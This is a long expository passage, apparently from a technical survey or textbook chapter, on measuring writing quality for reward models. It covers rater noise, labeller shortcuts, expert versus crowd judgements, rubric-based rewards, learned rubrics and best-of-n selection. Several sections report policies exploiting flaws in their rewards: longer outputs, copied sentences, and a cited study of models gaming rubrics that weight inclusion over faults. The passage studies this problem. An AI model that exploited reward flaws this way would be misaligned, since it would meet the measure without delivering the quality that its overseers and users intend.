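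The usual test of a reward model is how often it picks the same text as a human rater on pairs that it hasn't seen. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 100%, because raters make mistakes. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, a shared verdict, and that each expert independently gives this answer with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

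Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree 70% of the time, p is about 0.82. A reward model that always gave the shared verdict would match a single expert's choices about 82% of the time, and no model could be expected to do better on such labels. The cap is higher if the test uses the majority vote of three experts, because their mistakes partly cancel.

| Two experts agree | Perfect model matches one expert | Perfect model matches a majority of three |
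|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

A reward model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement between raters is not the ceiling. A model that matches experts 70% of the time, when they match each other 70% of the time, is only about as good as one expert. For example, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, and labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. By the formula, a perfect model would have agreed with them on about 79%, so the model still had much room to improve.

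Asking several people about each pair reduces noise but multiplies the cost. Repeated judgements are probably worth most in the held-out test, because random mistakes in the training data partly average out over the pairs anyway. Similarly, when Freitag and colleagues simulated a fixed budget of 900 ratings, they estimated each system's quality more accurately from a few sentences in each of many documents than from many sentences in fewer documents.

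### Experts who want different things

The calculation doesn't work if there is no shared verdict. Take the earlier example of a coastal city that loses its water supply, where text A is coherent but ordinary and text C is original but badly connected. Suppose 70% of experts put coherence first and always choose A, while 30% put originality first and always choose C. None of them makes a mistake. Two experts picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the same probability as if there were a shared verdict that each expert got right 70% of the time.

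The agreement rate can be the same whether experts are noisy or divided, and the reward model then learns the same 0.85 lead for A in both cases. Asking more experts brings the majority closer to the right answer if they are noisy, but if they are divided, it only measures the size of the majority more precisely, and the model treats the minority's consistent taste as error.

An engineer can check which situation applies by showing raters the same pair again some weeks later, since noisy raters, unlike those with firm standards, will contradict themselves. The engineer can also compare agreement within groups of raters with agreement between groups. If the raters do hold different standards, the engineer can fit a separate reward model for each group or write instructions that set the standard in advance. Instructions don't always work, though. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding by Jafari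 Meimandi and colleagues (2026) that psychiatrists agree poorly about model responses even when they use a shared, calibrated rubric.

The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. When they all make the same mistake, their agreement makes the data look more reliable than it is.

### Labellers' shortcuts

This is probably what happened to Ziegler and colleagues when they tuned a model on 60,000 labels to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They told labellers to mark down false statements but didn't mention copying. The tuned model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

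Copying does keep summaries mostly truthful. When the researchers checked the tuned model's summaries, 26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news contained only statements that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human summaries. But labellers also preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. A program that copied the opening sentences beat the tuned model 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly checking whether the sentences appeared in the source, which is a quick way to do the work.

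The agreement rates hint at this, since labellers who share a shortcut would agree with each other more than with people who read carefully. When choosing the best of four summaries, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time. On the sentiment task, where copying played no role, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the researchers 44% of the time. (The paper's detailed table gives the 46% for summaries and the 38% for sentiment as agreement between labellers, but its main text gives them as agreement between a researcher and a labeller.) However, the figures that involve researchers have a margin of error of 5 points, so the pattern could be due to chance.

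Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed how they had collected the labels. The reward model trained on labels as they came in, so by the time anyone identified a poor labeller, it had already learned from some of that person's choices. They recommended collecting labels in batches, with time for checks in between.

OpenAI followed this advice in the 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read it. When comparing pairs of summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73%, where chance is 50%. The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

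The tuned models no longer depended on copying. Labellers preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size that had learned only from human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the tuned models' longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger tuned model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before.

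Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model by having labellers make small improvements to summaries, then checking whether the model preferred the improved version. It did so 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The reward model had evidently learned to favour longer summaries, and a policy trained on its scores would quickly learn to write them. The researchers had tried to limit this problem by keeping only posts with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, but the bias remained.

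More data would have improved the reward model only slowly. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The labels had already taken thousands of hours.

### Professionals and crowds in translation

Labels are this expensive, so it matters whether cheaper raters would be good enough. Freitag and colleagues separated the effect of the rater from that of the rating format. They had crowd workers and professional translators rate on the same scale, from 0 to 6, and had other professionals mark errors. All of them judged ten translations of the same news texts, some by machines and some by people, for English–German and Chinese–English.

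Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever format they used. On Chinese–English, crowd workers using the same scale placed one of the two human translations seventh. Their average scores for the ten English–German versions ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

Experience alone may not be enough to make raters reliable. Researchers and translators gave the official English–German ratings at WMT 2020, a yearly translation competition, and ranked one human translation last of the ten translations compared. Its translator had deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible. The professionals in the study by Freitag and colleagues ranked it third, ahead of all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think that less careful raters favour literal translations because they are easy to check. This bias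 resembles the preference for copied sentences in the summaries.

For ranking whole systems, the rating format mattered less than the rater, and the professionals' scale ratings and marked errors mostly gave the same order. But for single sentences, the two had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders. This is a problem for rewards, which have to score single texts accurately. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), raters who mark errors also agree with each other clearly more than raters who use scales, with agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English.

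Professional raters differ in how strict they are. On Chinese–English translations, the strictest rater deducted an average of 6.27 points per sentence and the most lenient 3.50, although each had a similar share of the work. Freitag and colleagues recommend having the same people rate all the versions being compared, where possible, so that differences in strictness cancel out.

They estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. One way to spend less is to mark errors only for the most important results. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) uses error marking for its main results and a quicker scale for side experiments, with professional translators doing both.

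### Trained writers and general readers

Translators at least share an aim, since everyone wants the meaning to survive. With fiction, it's less clear that experts and other readers want the same thing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with language models. The writers and the models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. In one condition, the models got only a prompt with instructions and 20 sample passages. In the other, the researchers tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. (That is a way of learning from expert texts, without any ratings.)

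The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and model excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers report the results as odds ratios, and as shares for the tuned models only. Converting the remaining odds ratios in the same way gives these shares of choices in favour of the model:

| Readers | Quality, prompted | Quality, tuned | Style, prompted | Style, tuned |
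|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

General readers and trained writers tend to have opposite preferences when judging the quality of prompted text. A reward model fitted to the general readers would push a policy towards prose that the trained writers reject almost three times out of four, and collecting more judgements from general readers would only make this more certain.

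The general readers also show that a group can agree barely more often than chance and still have a clear preference on average. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for the quality of prompted text, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Yet over 2,850 judgements they favoured the models far too often for luck to explain, since random choices would have given the models about 50%.

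The trained writers' preferences aren't obviously right. They were comparing the models' writing with that of members of their own group, and some of their dislike may have been a reaction to recognisable machine habits, such as clichés. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the detector's confidence. After tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of the excerpts instead of 97%, and the trained writers came to prefer the models' writing too. Choosing raters partly means choosing an audience, so a publisher of popular fiction might reasonably rely on general readers' preferences.

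Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 for ten comparisons of quality and $100 for ten comparisons of style. General readers got about $15 an hour. At the quality rate of $7.50 per comparison, a dataset as large as the one by Stiennon and colleagues would cost nearly half a million dollars.

### Writers' edits as a reward

Collecting edits is one way to get more training data from each hour of an expert's time. In their work on writing rewards, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and improved by professional writers, with about eight edits in each. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The 1,000 paragraphs in the training set gave 4,000 training examples, because each provided two scored versions and a comparison between them in both orders. The researchers trained several reward models on these examples, and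 a fairly small network did best.

They tested it on 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The table compares it with o3, an OpenAI model prompted to act as a judge, and with the AI detector Pangram, which picks the text that looks less machine-written. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which the method agreed with the human judgement.

| Dataset | Pairs | Raters | Edit-trained model | o3 | Detector |
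|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Experts | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | Experts | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| LAMP (edited paragraphs) | 1,206 | Experts | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Experts | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Crowd | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

The average of 74% overstates how well the edit-trained model judges quality, because it includes Synthetic Mirror. Every pair in that dataset sets a human text against a machine's, and the detector gets all of them right without measuring quality. Without that dataset, the edit-trained model averages 68% and o3 averages 63%. Training on edits could also teach the model to pick out human writing rather than judge quality, since the better text in every training pair is the one a person has worked on. But the model can't have learned only that,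 because in Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, it still agrees with the experts 67% of the time, while the detector does no better than chance.

The edit-trained model performs at chance on the crowd's judgements. The researchers suggest this may be because these judgements are broader and noisier. Another possible reason, suggested by the results for general readers, is that the crowd and professional editors want different things.

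Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked nine professional writers to rank three versions of each of 100 drafts, with three writers ranking each draft. The writers were paid $100 for ten rankings. One version was the original, and the other two were revisions by a model, including the one the reward model had picked as the best. The reward model agreed with the writers on 66% of pairs. Writers preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A gain of a few tenths of a point during tuning is therefore very weak evidence of an improvement. The reward model agreed more often with the majority of the three writers than with individual writers, as the noise calculation would predict.

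A model trained only on edited machine text has little basis for judging better writing. The researchers therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, with a fixed score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, with a fixed score of 7.5. The retrained model gave excerpts from 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, well above its scores for language model text. Most of those authors weren't in the training data, so the model had learned something general about their prose. But nobody had rated the added paragraphs individually, so a reward built this way depends on the assumption that famous writers write well.

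### Upvotes as ratings

Websites collect preferences at no cost to the researcher. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories to a given prompt. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better. This gave 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 more recent test pairs, more than any budget for expert raters is likely to cover.

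Upvotes depend on more than quality, and the researchers tried to remove the most obvious other influences. An earlier story has more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes came later. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a difference of at least 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

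The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about timing levelled off at 65% accuracy. It reached 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without the correction for length, and it nearly always preferred the longer story. The best model trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models prompted as judges, reached 73%. *EnGRICH* still uses the LitBench test. It presents each pair in both orders because a judge may favour whichever story comes first.

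The 78% is hard to compare with the cap for single raters because each upvote count combines many readers' votes. Testing the reward on new text is a better check. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst. They showed each pair to between 10 and 13 of 46 crowd workers. The workers chose the higher-reward story 57% of the time and the other 41%, a small margin given that the two stories were the extremes out of 64.

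This may be partly because the training data contained only stories written by people, whereas these were machine-written. Crowd workers also rate inconsistently and may not share the forum's tastes. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. They acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They suggest collecting richer judgements, such as ratings against a rubric.

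Good accuracy on held-out pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable when a language model is trained on it. Baldo and colleagues tuned a model on the LitBench reward for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but the tuned model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

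## Rubrics and model judges in place of experts

Once tuning has moved a policy away from the texts that people rated, people can rate its new texts. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard remedy, but an expensive and slow one. For example, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, tuned models on about 110,000 prompts and sampled eight answers to each, which makes 880,000 texts in one pass through the data. At five minutes per text, one expert would need about 40 years of full-time work to rate them. Experts can't rate the texts in advance either, because the current version of the model writes them during training, and training can't continue until the scores arrive.

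An expert writes a rubric listing what a good answer to a given prompt needs, and a language model judge checks every new answer against it. The amount of expert work then depends on the number of prompts instead of the number of answers. For HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 clinical conversations, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria.

With a rubric, unlike a reward model fitted to choices, engineers can also see what is being rewarded. If a strange answer gets a high score, they can look up which criteria the judge ticked and rewrite them. The disadvantage is that someone has to describe quality in words, and scores were attractive in the first place because this is hard.

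### From a checklist to a number

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks a fault. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program combines the answers:

reward = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose two criteria have weights of 5 and 3, and a fault has a weight of −2. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 0 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets the same result by phrasing faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault.

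*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses another formula, which subtracts the weights of the faults committed, divides by the positive weights alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The same answer gets 5/8, or about 0.63. The two formulas rank the answers to one prompt in the same order, except where the limits create ties. The choice therefore makes little difference in GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. But an empty answer, which commits no faults, gets 0.2 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

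Easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Gunjal and colleagues present a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the safe dose for the first four hours is about 150. An answer could apply the formula and interpret the blood values correctly, then recommend all 780 units at once. It would miss the criterion on safe dosing and everything related to it, but still earn 10 of the 23 points, for a reward of 0.43.

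*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with this by labelling some criteria as essential. The reward is zero if the answer fails one of them or only partly meets two. This would give the dangerous answer no reward, but every failing answer gets the same zero, so a weak model gets no information about which of its failures came closest to passing.

Weights can also mislead when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, because criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026). If meeting one criterion typically raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the problem but leaves many answers tied. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) notes that a plain sum also ignores that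 criteria can depend on each other. For example, a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis probably shouldn't earn full marks for clarity.

The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. A single rating avoids tuning the weights by hand, but it hides how the judge traded off the criteria.

### Rubrics compared with a single rating

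Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, tested whether rubrics make a better reward than a judge's rating given without criteria. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scale reports that on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model tuned on the single rating scored 0.2489 and the one tuned on rubrics scored 0.3194, a relative gain of 28%. The current version of the paper reports a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench.

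A further experiment helps explain where the gain comes from. All the models in this table were trained with a judge that gave one overall rating, but they differ in what the judge was given.

| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
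| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer without a rubric gives almost two thirds of the total gain. A rubric written without a reference answer does about as well. A rubric written from a reference answer does better and roughly matches the physicians' own rubrics, which suggests that a model can write usable criteria if it has an expert's answer to work from.

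HealthBench grades answers against physicians' rubrics, so training on rubrics prepares models for this kind of test. But this similarity can't explain all the gains from rubric training, because models tuned on science rubrics also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test.

The criteria have to fit the prompt. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", the model did worse than with a separate rubric for each prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written rubrics for specific questions were better than coarser ones at identifying the better answer. The details of the rubric seem to matter less. Removing the fault criteria left the HealthBench score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, a difference small enough to be noise.

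### Telling excellent from good

A rubric that scores an essay on whether it has a thesis and supports it with evidence can separate a bad essay from a decent one, but it will give two good essays full marks even if one is better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward most needs to be accurate when comparing good outputs. Strong tuning (a small β) concentrates the probability on the outputs with the highest rewards, so the reward's ordering of the rest hardly matters.

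They make this exact by assuming that the true quality of the base model's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward puts the outputs in a possibly wrong order but uses the same range of numbers. The KL divergence then depends only on β, so one can compare different mistakes at an equal distance from the base model. Putting two values of β into their formula gives these averages for true quality, which is 0.50 before tuning:

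| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Worse half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Under light tuning, a reward that ranks the worse half of the texts in reverse order does about as much damage as one that reverses the better half. Under strong tuning, reversing the worse half does almost no damage, while reversing the better half removes three quarters of the gain.

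The example also limits the claim. If the reward reverses the order of only the top tenth of outputs, average quality at β = 0.1 is still 0.89, because all the misranked outputs are very good. The serious damage comes from mediocre outputs that get top scores. However, quality here is a rank among the base model's own outputs, and a reader might see a big difference between the best text in ten and the best in a thousand.

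To make a rubric better at distinguishing among the best answers, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from strong models and score them with the current rubric. A language model then describes how the two highest-scoring answers differ and turns the differences into new criteria. They repeat the process with the new rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the tuned model's answers to those of a stronger model from the same family.

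| Training | General prompts | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a strong model's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four pairs of great and diverse answers | 39.7% | 34.4% |

"Good" and "great" refer to the models that wrote the answers, a weaker and a stronger version of Google's Gemini 2.5. Training with the initial rubrics worked less well than plain imitation, and only rubrics refined on great answers did better. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so these percentages measure how well the training passed on GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up to keep differences between two models' preferences from affecting the comparison. But the health model also improved from 0.300 to 0.351 on an expert-written benchmark,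 so the gain isn't limited to GPT-4.1's judgments.

### Making rubrics in bulk

*RubricHub* applies a similar idea to its 110,000 prompts. A model first drafts criteria while looking at a sample answer, because criteria written from the prompt alone tend to be generic. Another prompt then merges several models' drafts into one list. Finally, a model looks at two of the best answers and adds criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular edge case efficiently. The writing prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average, and even Qwen3-235B, a very large model, averages only about 0.6.

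On HealthBench, a model tuned on rubrics from a single simple prompt scored 60.9. Adding sample answers and general principles for rubric writing raised the score to 63.8. Merging several models' drafts then raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The harder criteria helped more on a second medical test, where they raised the score from 75.6 to 79.5.

The gains for writing are smaller. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two stages, first to imitate GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics, then with reinforcement learning on the rubric reward. The second stage raised the HealthBench score by 25 points, from 44.4 to 69.3. It added 7 points on WritingBench, which covers mostly practical writing, and only 3.5 on a test of creative writing. A plausible reason is that a medical answer improves when it includes more of the right facts,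 which a checklist can list, while a story doesn't improve just by including more.

The judge also has to apply the criteria correctly. On 940 criteria, a judge with 7 billion parameters agreed moderately with people (kappa 0.58), and judges with 30 billion or more reached 0.74 to 0.80. Adding criteria with negative weights, which penalize faults, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on these criteria, so they left them out.

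Rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes more than they penalise its faults. One reason is that it is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed rubrics that put 90.2% of their weight on what an answer should contain and 8.6% on what it should avoid. Models can learn to exploit this imbalance.

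*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics specifically for writing. In a process called "mining", Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for a given request, merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, and describes what a text at each score level looks like. For the quality of an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the writer explains the connection. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum, so without merging, a quality listed twice would count twice.

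Unusually, the writing model receives the rubric both in training and in use. A small second model writes a rubric for each new request, and a program adds it to the prompt. The tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.863 on WritingBench, up from 0.681, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.871, up from 0.713. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.097 lower with rubrics produced in one step, without mining.

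Some of this gain may come from the longer prompt rather than the tuning. The smaller model also scores higher than Qwen3-32B (0.788), which wrote its rubrics and example texts and graded its answers, and slightly higher than the much larger Kimi-K2 (0.859). WritingBench uses a trained critic model to score texts against criteria written for each request, which favors a model that has learned to work through such criteria. Zhao and colleagues say that checks with four model evaluators and four human experts also support the improvement.

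### Judges that prefer model text

All these methods rely on the judge's ability to recognise better writing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this at Meta. They removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from well-written computer science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged each replacement against the original, with each pair shown in both orders.

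The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of pairs, depending on the writer and the judge. A rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 set up a standard procedure for writing rubrics, the model's section scored higher every time.

The reason again seems to be that the scoring rewards inclusion. The standard rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and gave a section points for mentioning them. Models tend to squeeze a summary of the whole paper into every section, which scores well. A human expert leaves out of the introduction whatever belongs elsewhere, and loses points for each omission. Training on this reward would teach a model to summarize the whole paper in each section even more often.

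The judges could be right and the experts wrong. Li and colleagues assume that the expert's section is better, which is plausible for papers selected for their quality, but their experiment doesn't test this assumption.

### Learning rubrics from expert texts

Their method, RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), uses this assumption to get training data from the large amount of good writing experts have already published, so nobody has to collect new ratings. The researchers split an expert text into a context and a continuation, then have a model write its own continuation. The expert's version should score higher, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the rubric.

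They don't write the rubrics themselves or train the judge. They improve the instructions, called a meta-prompt, that tell a model how to write a rubric for a given context:

1. A model follows the current meta-prompt and writes a rubric for each training example.
2. The judge scores the expert's and the model's continuations against it. The average difference is the gap.
3. Another model, the optimiser, receives the meta-prompt, the gap and the examples where the rubric failed, and revises the meta-prompt to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
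4. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

The meta-prompt has a maximum length, so the optimiser has to replace or combine instructions instead of continually adding them. In a first trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, human sections averaged 3.4 points and the model's averaged 7.6 under the original meta-prompt. After seven rounds, the human sections averaged 5.0 and the model's 2.7. The later rubrics depended less on each paper's content and rewarded a section for keeping to its purpose, selecting what matters and being concise.

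Tuning then uses the learned rubrics as the reward. Once the policy improves, the researchers search for new rubrics that separate its texts from the experts', train on those as well, and repeat until the optimiser finds no gap between the two sets of texts. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them.

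### The three writing tasks

Li and colleagues tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on three tasks. It wrote a missing section of a paper from the rest of the paper, continued public-domain fiction, and wrote a Wikipedia section from only the article's title and the section heading. The rubrics for the fiction task came from prize-winning authors. Each task set a target length, because without one the models wrote paper sections two or three times as long as the originals and got higher scores for the extra length. A large Qwen model judged the texts during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final ones. The scores are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

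| Writer | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before tuning | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after tuning | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

On papers and stories, the tuned model overtook every other model in the comparison, including far more expensive ones, but it stayed far behind on Wikipedia. The researchers partly blame the training judge, which they consider too weak for this task. The model may also have lacked the facts an encyclopedia section needs, since it had to supply them from memory. Tuning on a few thousand examples can change how a model selects and arranges what it knows, but it probably can't add much knowledge. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored only 2.9 on Wikipedia.

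These scores come from rubrics that the same method produced. For stories and Wikipedia, they are the rubrics the model trained on, with only the judge changed. Papers offer a stricter test, because the researchers learned three sets of rubrics, trained on the first two, and kept the third for evaluation. (The overall score for papers is the lowest of the three.)

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
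|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first two | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training raised the score on its own rubrics well above the human level, but the score on the second set fell sharply and the score on the third didn't change. The model had mainly learned to satisfy one set of criteria. The second round reversed that fall and raised the score on the third set from 8.4 to 9.6. The gain on the third set is the best evidence from the rubrics that the writing improved more generally, although that set was made with the same method and kind of expert text as the other two.

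The researchers then compared texts from before and after tuning without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. Coin flips would give 16 or more out of 18 about once in 1,500 tries, so the result for paper sections is unlikely to be luck.

Bias is more likely, because the researchers rated the outputs themselves. They used their own publications for the paper sections, so they knew the subject well, but they also knew what their rubrics rewarded and how the untuned model tended to write. They say they preferred the tuned model because the untuned one writes miniature papers with too much detail, which the rubrics also penalised. In the stories, they noticed clichéd similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". A rater who has read many such outputs can often guess the source without a label. The researchers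 call both studies small and preliminary. They also compared the tuned model only with the untuned one, so the votes don't show whether readers would find the tuned model's sections nearly as good as the human originals, as the score of 9.6 implies.

### Quality or authorship

The loop widens the score gap between expert and model texts, and it can do so using any feature that distinguishes them, from good selection of material to a punctuation habit. A reward that scores expert texts higher might therefore be little more than an indirect AI detector.

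Some evidence suggests that the learned rubrics measure quality rather than just authorship. Their criteria are written in plain language and read like a good editor's advice. Li and colleagues also sorted human papers by writing quality. The best papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on the learned rubrics, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. If the rubrics measured only authorship, all three groups would have had about the same lead. But the quality ratings came from Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, so the check shows that two model-based measures agree. The weakest group's lead could mean either that GPT-5.6's writing is worse than theirs or that some of the gap is due to authorship.

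Under the second set of rubrics for papers, GPT-5.6 scores 11.5, and it and almost every other large model rank above the human originals. The rubrics therefore do not detect human authorship in general. They seem to describe the faults that the tuned model had at the time, and they are of little use for judging other models or people.

Tuning moved the model's average sentence length further from that of the original stories. Its sentences averaged 13 words before tuning and 27 after, compared with 17 in the originals, and its paragraphs became fewer and longer. The high rubric score therefore didn't come from matching such surface features, but this also means that the judge gave a high score to prose whose rhythm was less like the originals than before. When the researchers added a second reward, which a program computed from features such as sentence length and punctuation, the average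 sentence length fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

The most direct test would keep authorship constant by having experts rank pairs of texts that were both written by people, or both by the same model, and then checking whether the learned rubrics agree. The edit-trained reward model from the last section passed a test of this kind. Li and colleagues report no such test with human rankings.

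The method also can't detect when a model's text is better than the expert's. It counts each such case as a failure of the rubric, which the optimiser then tries to correct. Such cases may be rare with prize-winning novelists, but they will become more common as models improve. They also depend on the reader, since general readers already tended to prefer prompted model text to trained writers' work. The stopping rule is ambiguous too, because a vanished gap can mean that the model now writes as well as the experts or that the optimiser can't find the remaining difference. Muse Spark 1.1, when used as the optimiser, struggled to find a gap that Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K2.6 both found.

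## Selecting outputs and training on a score

An engineer can use a score from a metric, a reward model or a rubric to select among finished texts or to train the language model. Selection is much simpler to set up, so it makes sense to see how much it improves the text before trying training.

### Best-of-n

Returning the highest-scoring of n samples is usually called best-of-n. Each request requires generating and scoring n samples instead of generating just one. The samples don't depend on each other, so a provider can generate them in parallel, and users don't have to wait n times as long.

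*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often the highest-reward text among n samples has a higher reward than one fresh sample from the same model. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 texts is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability is n/(n + 1), or 94% with 16 samples.

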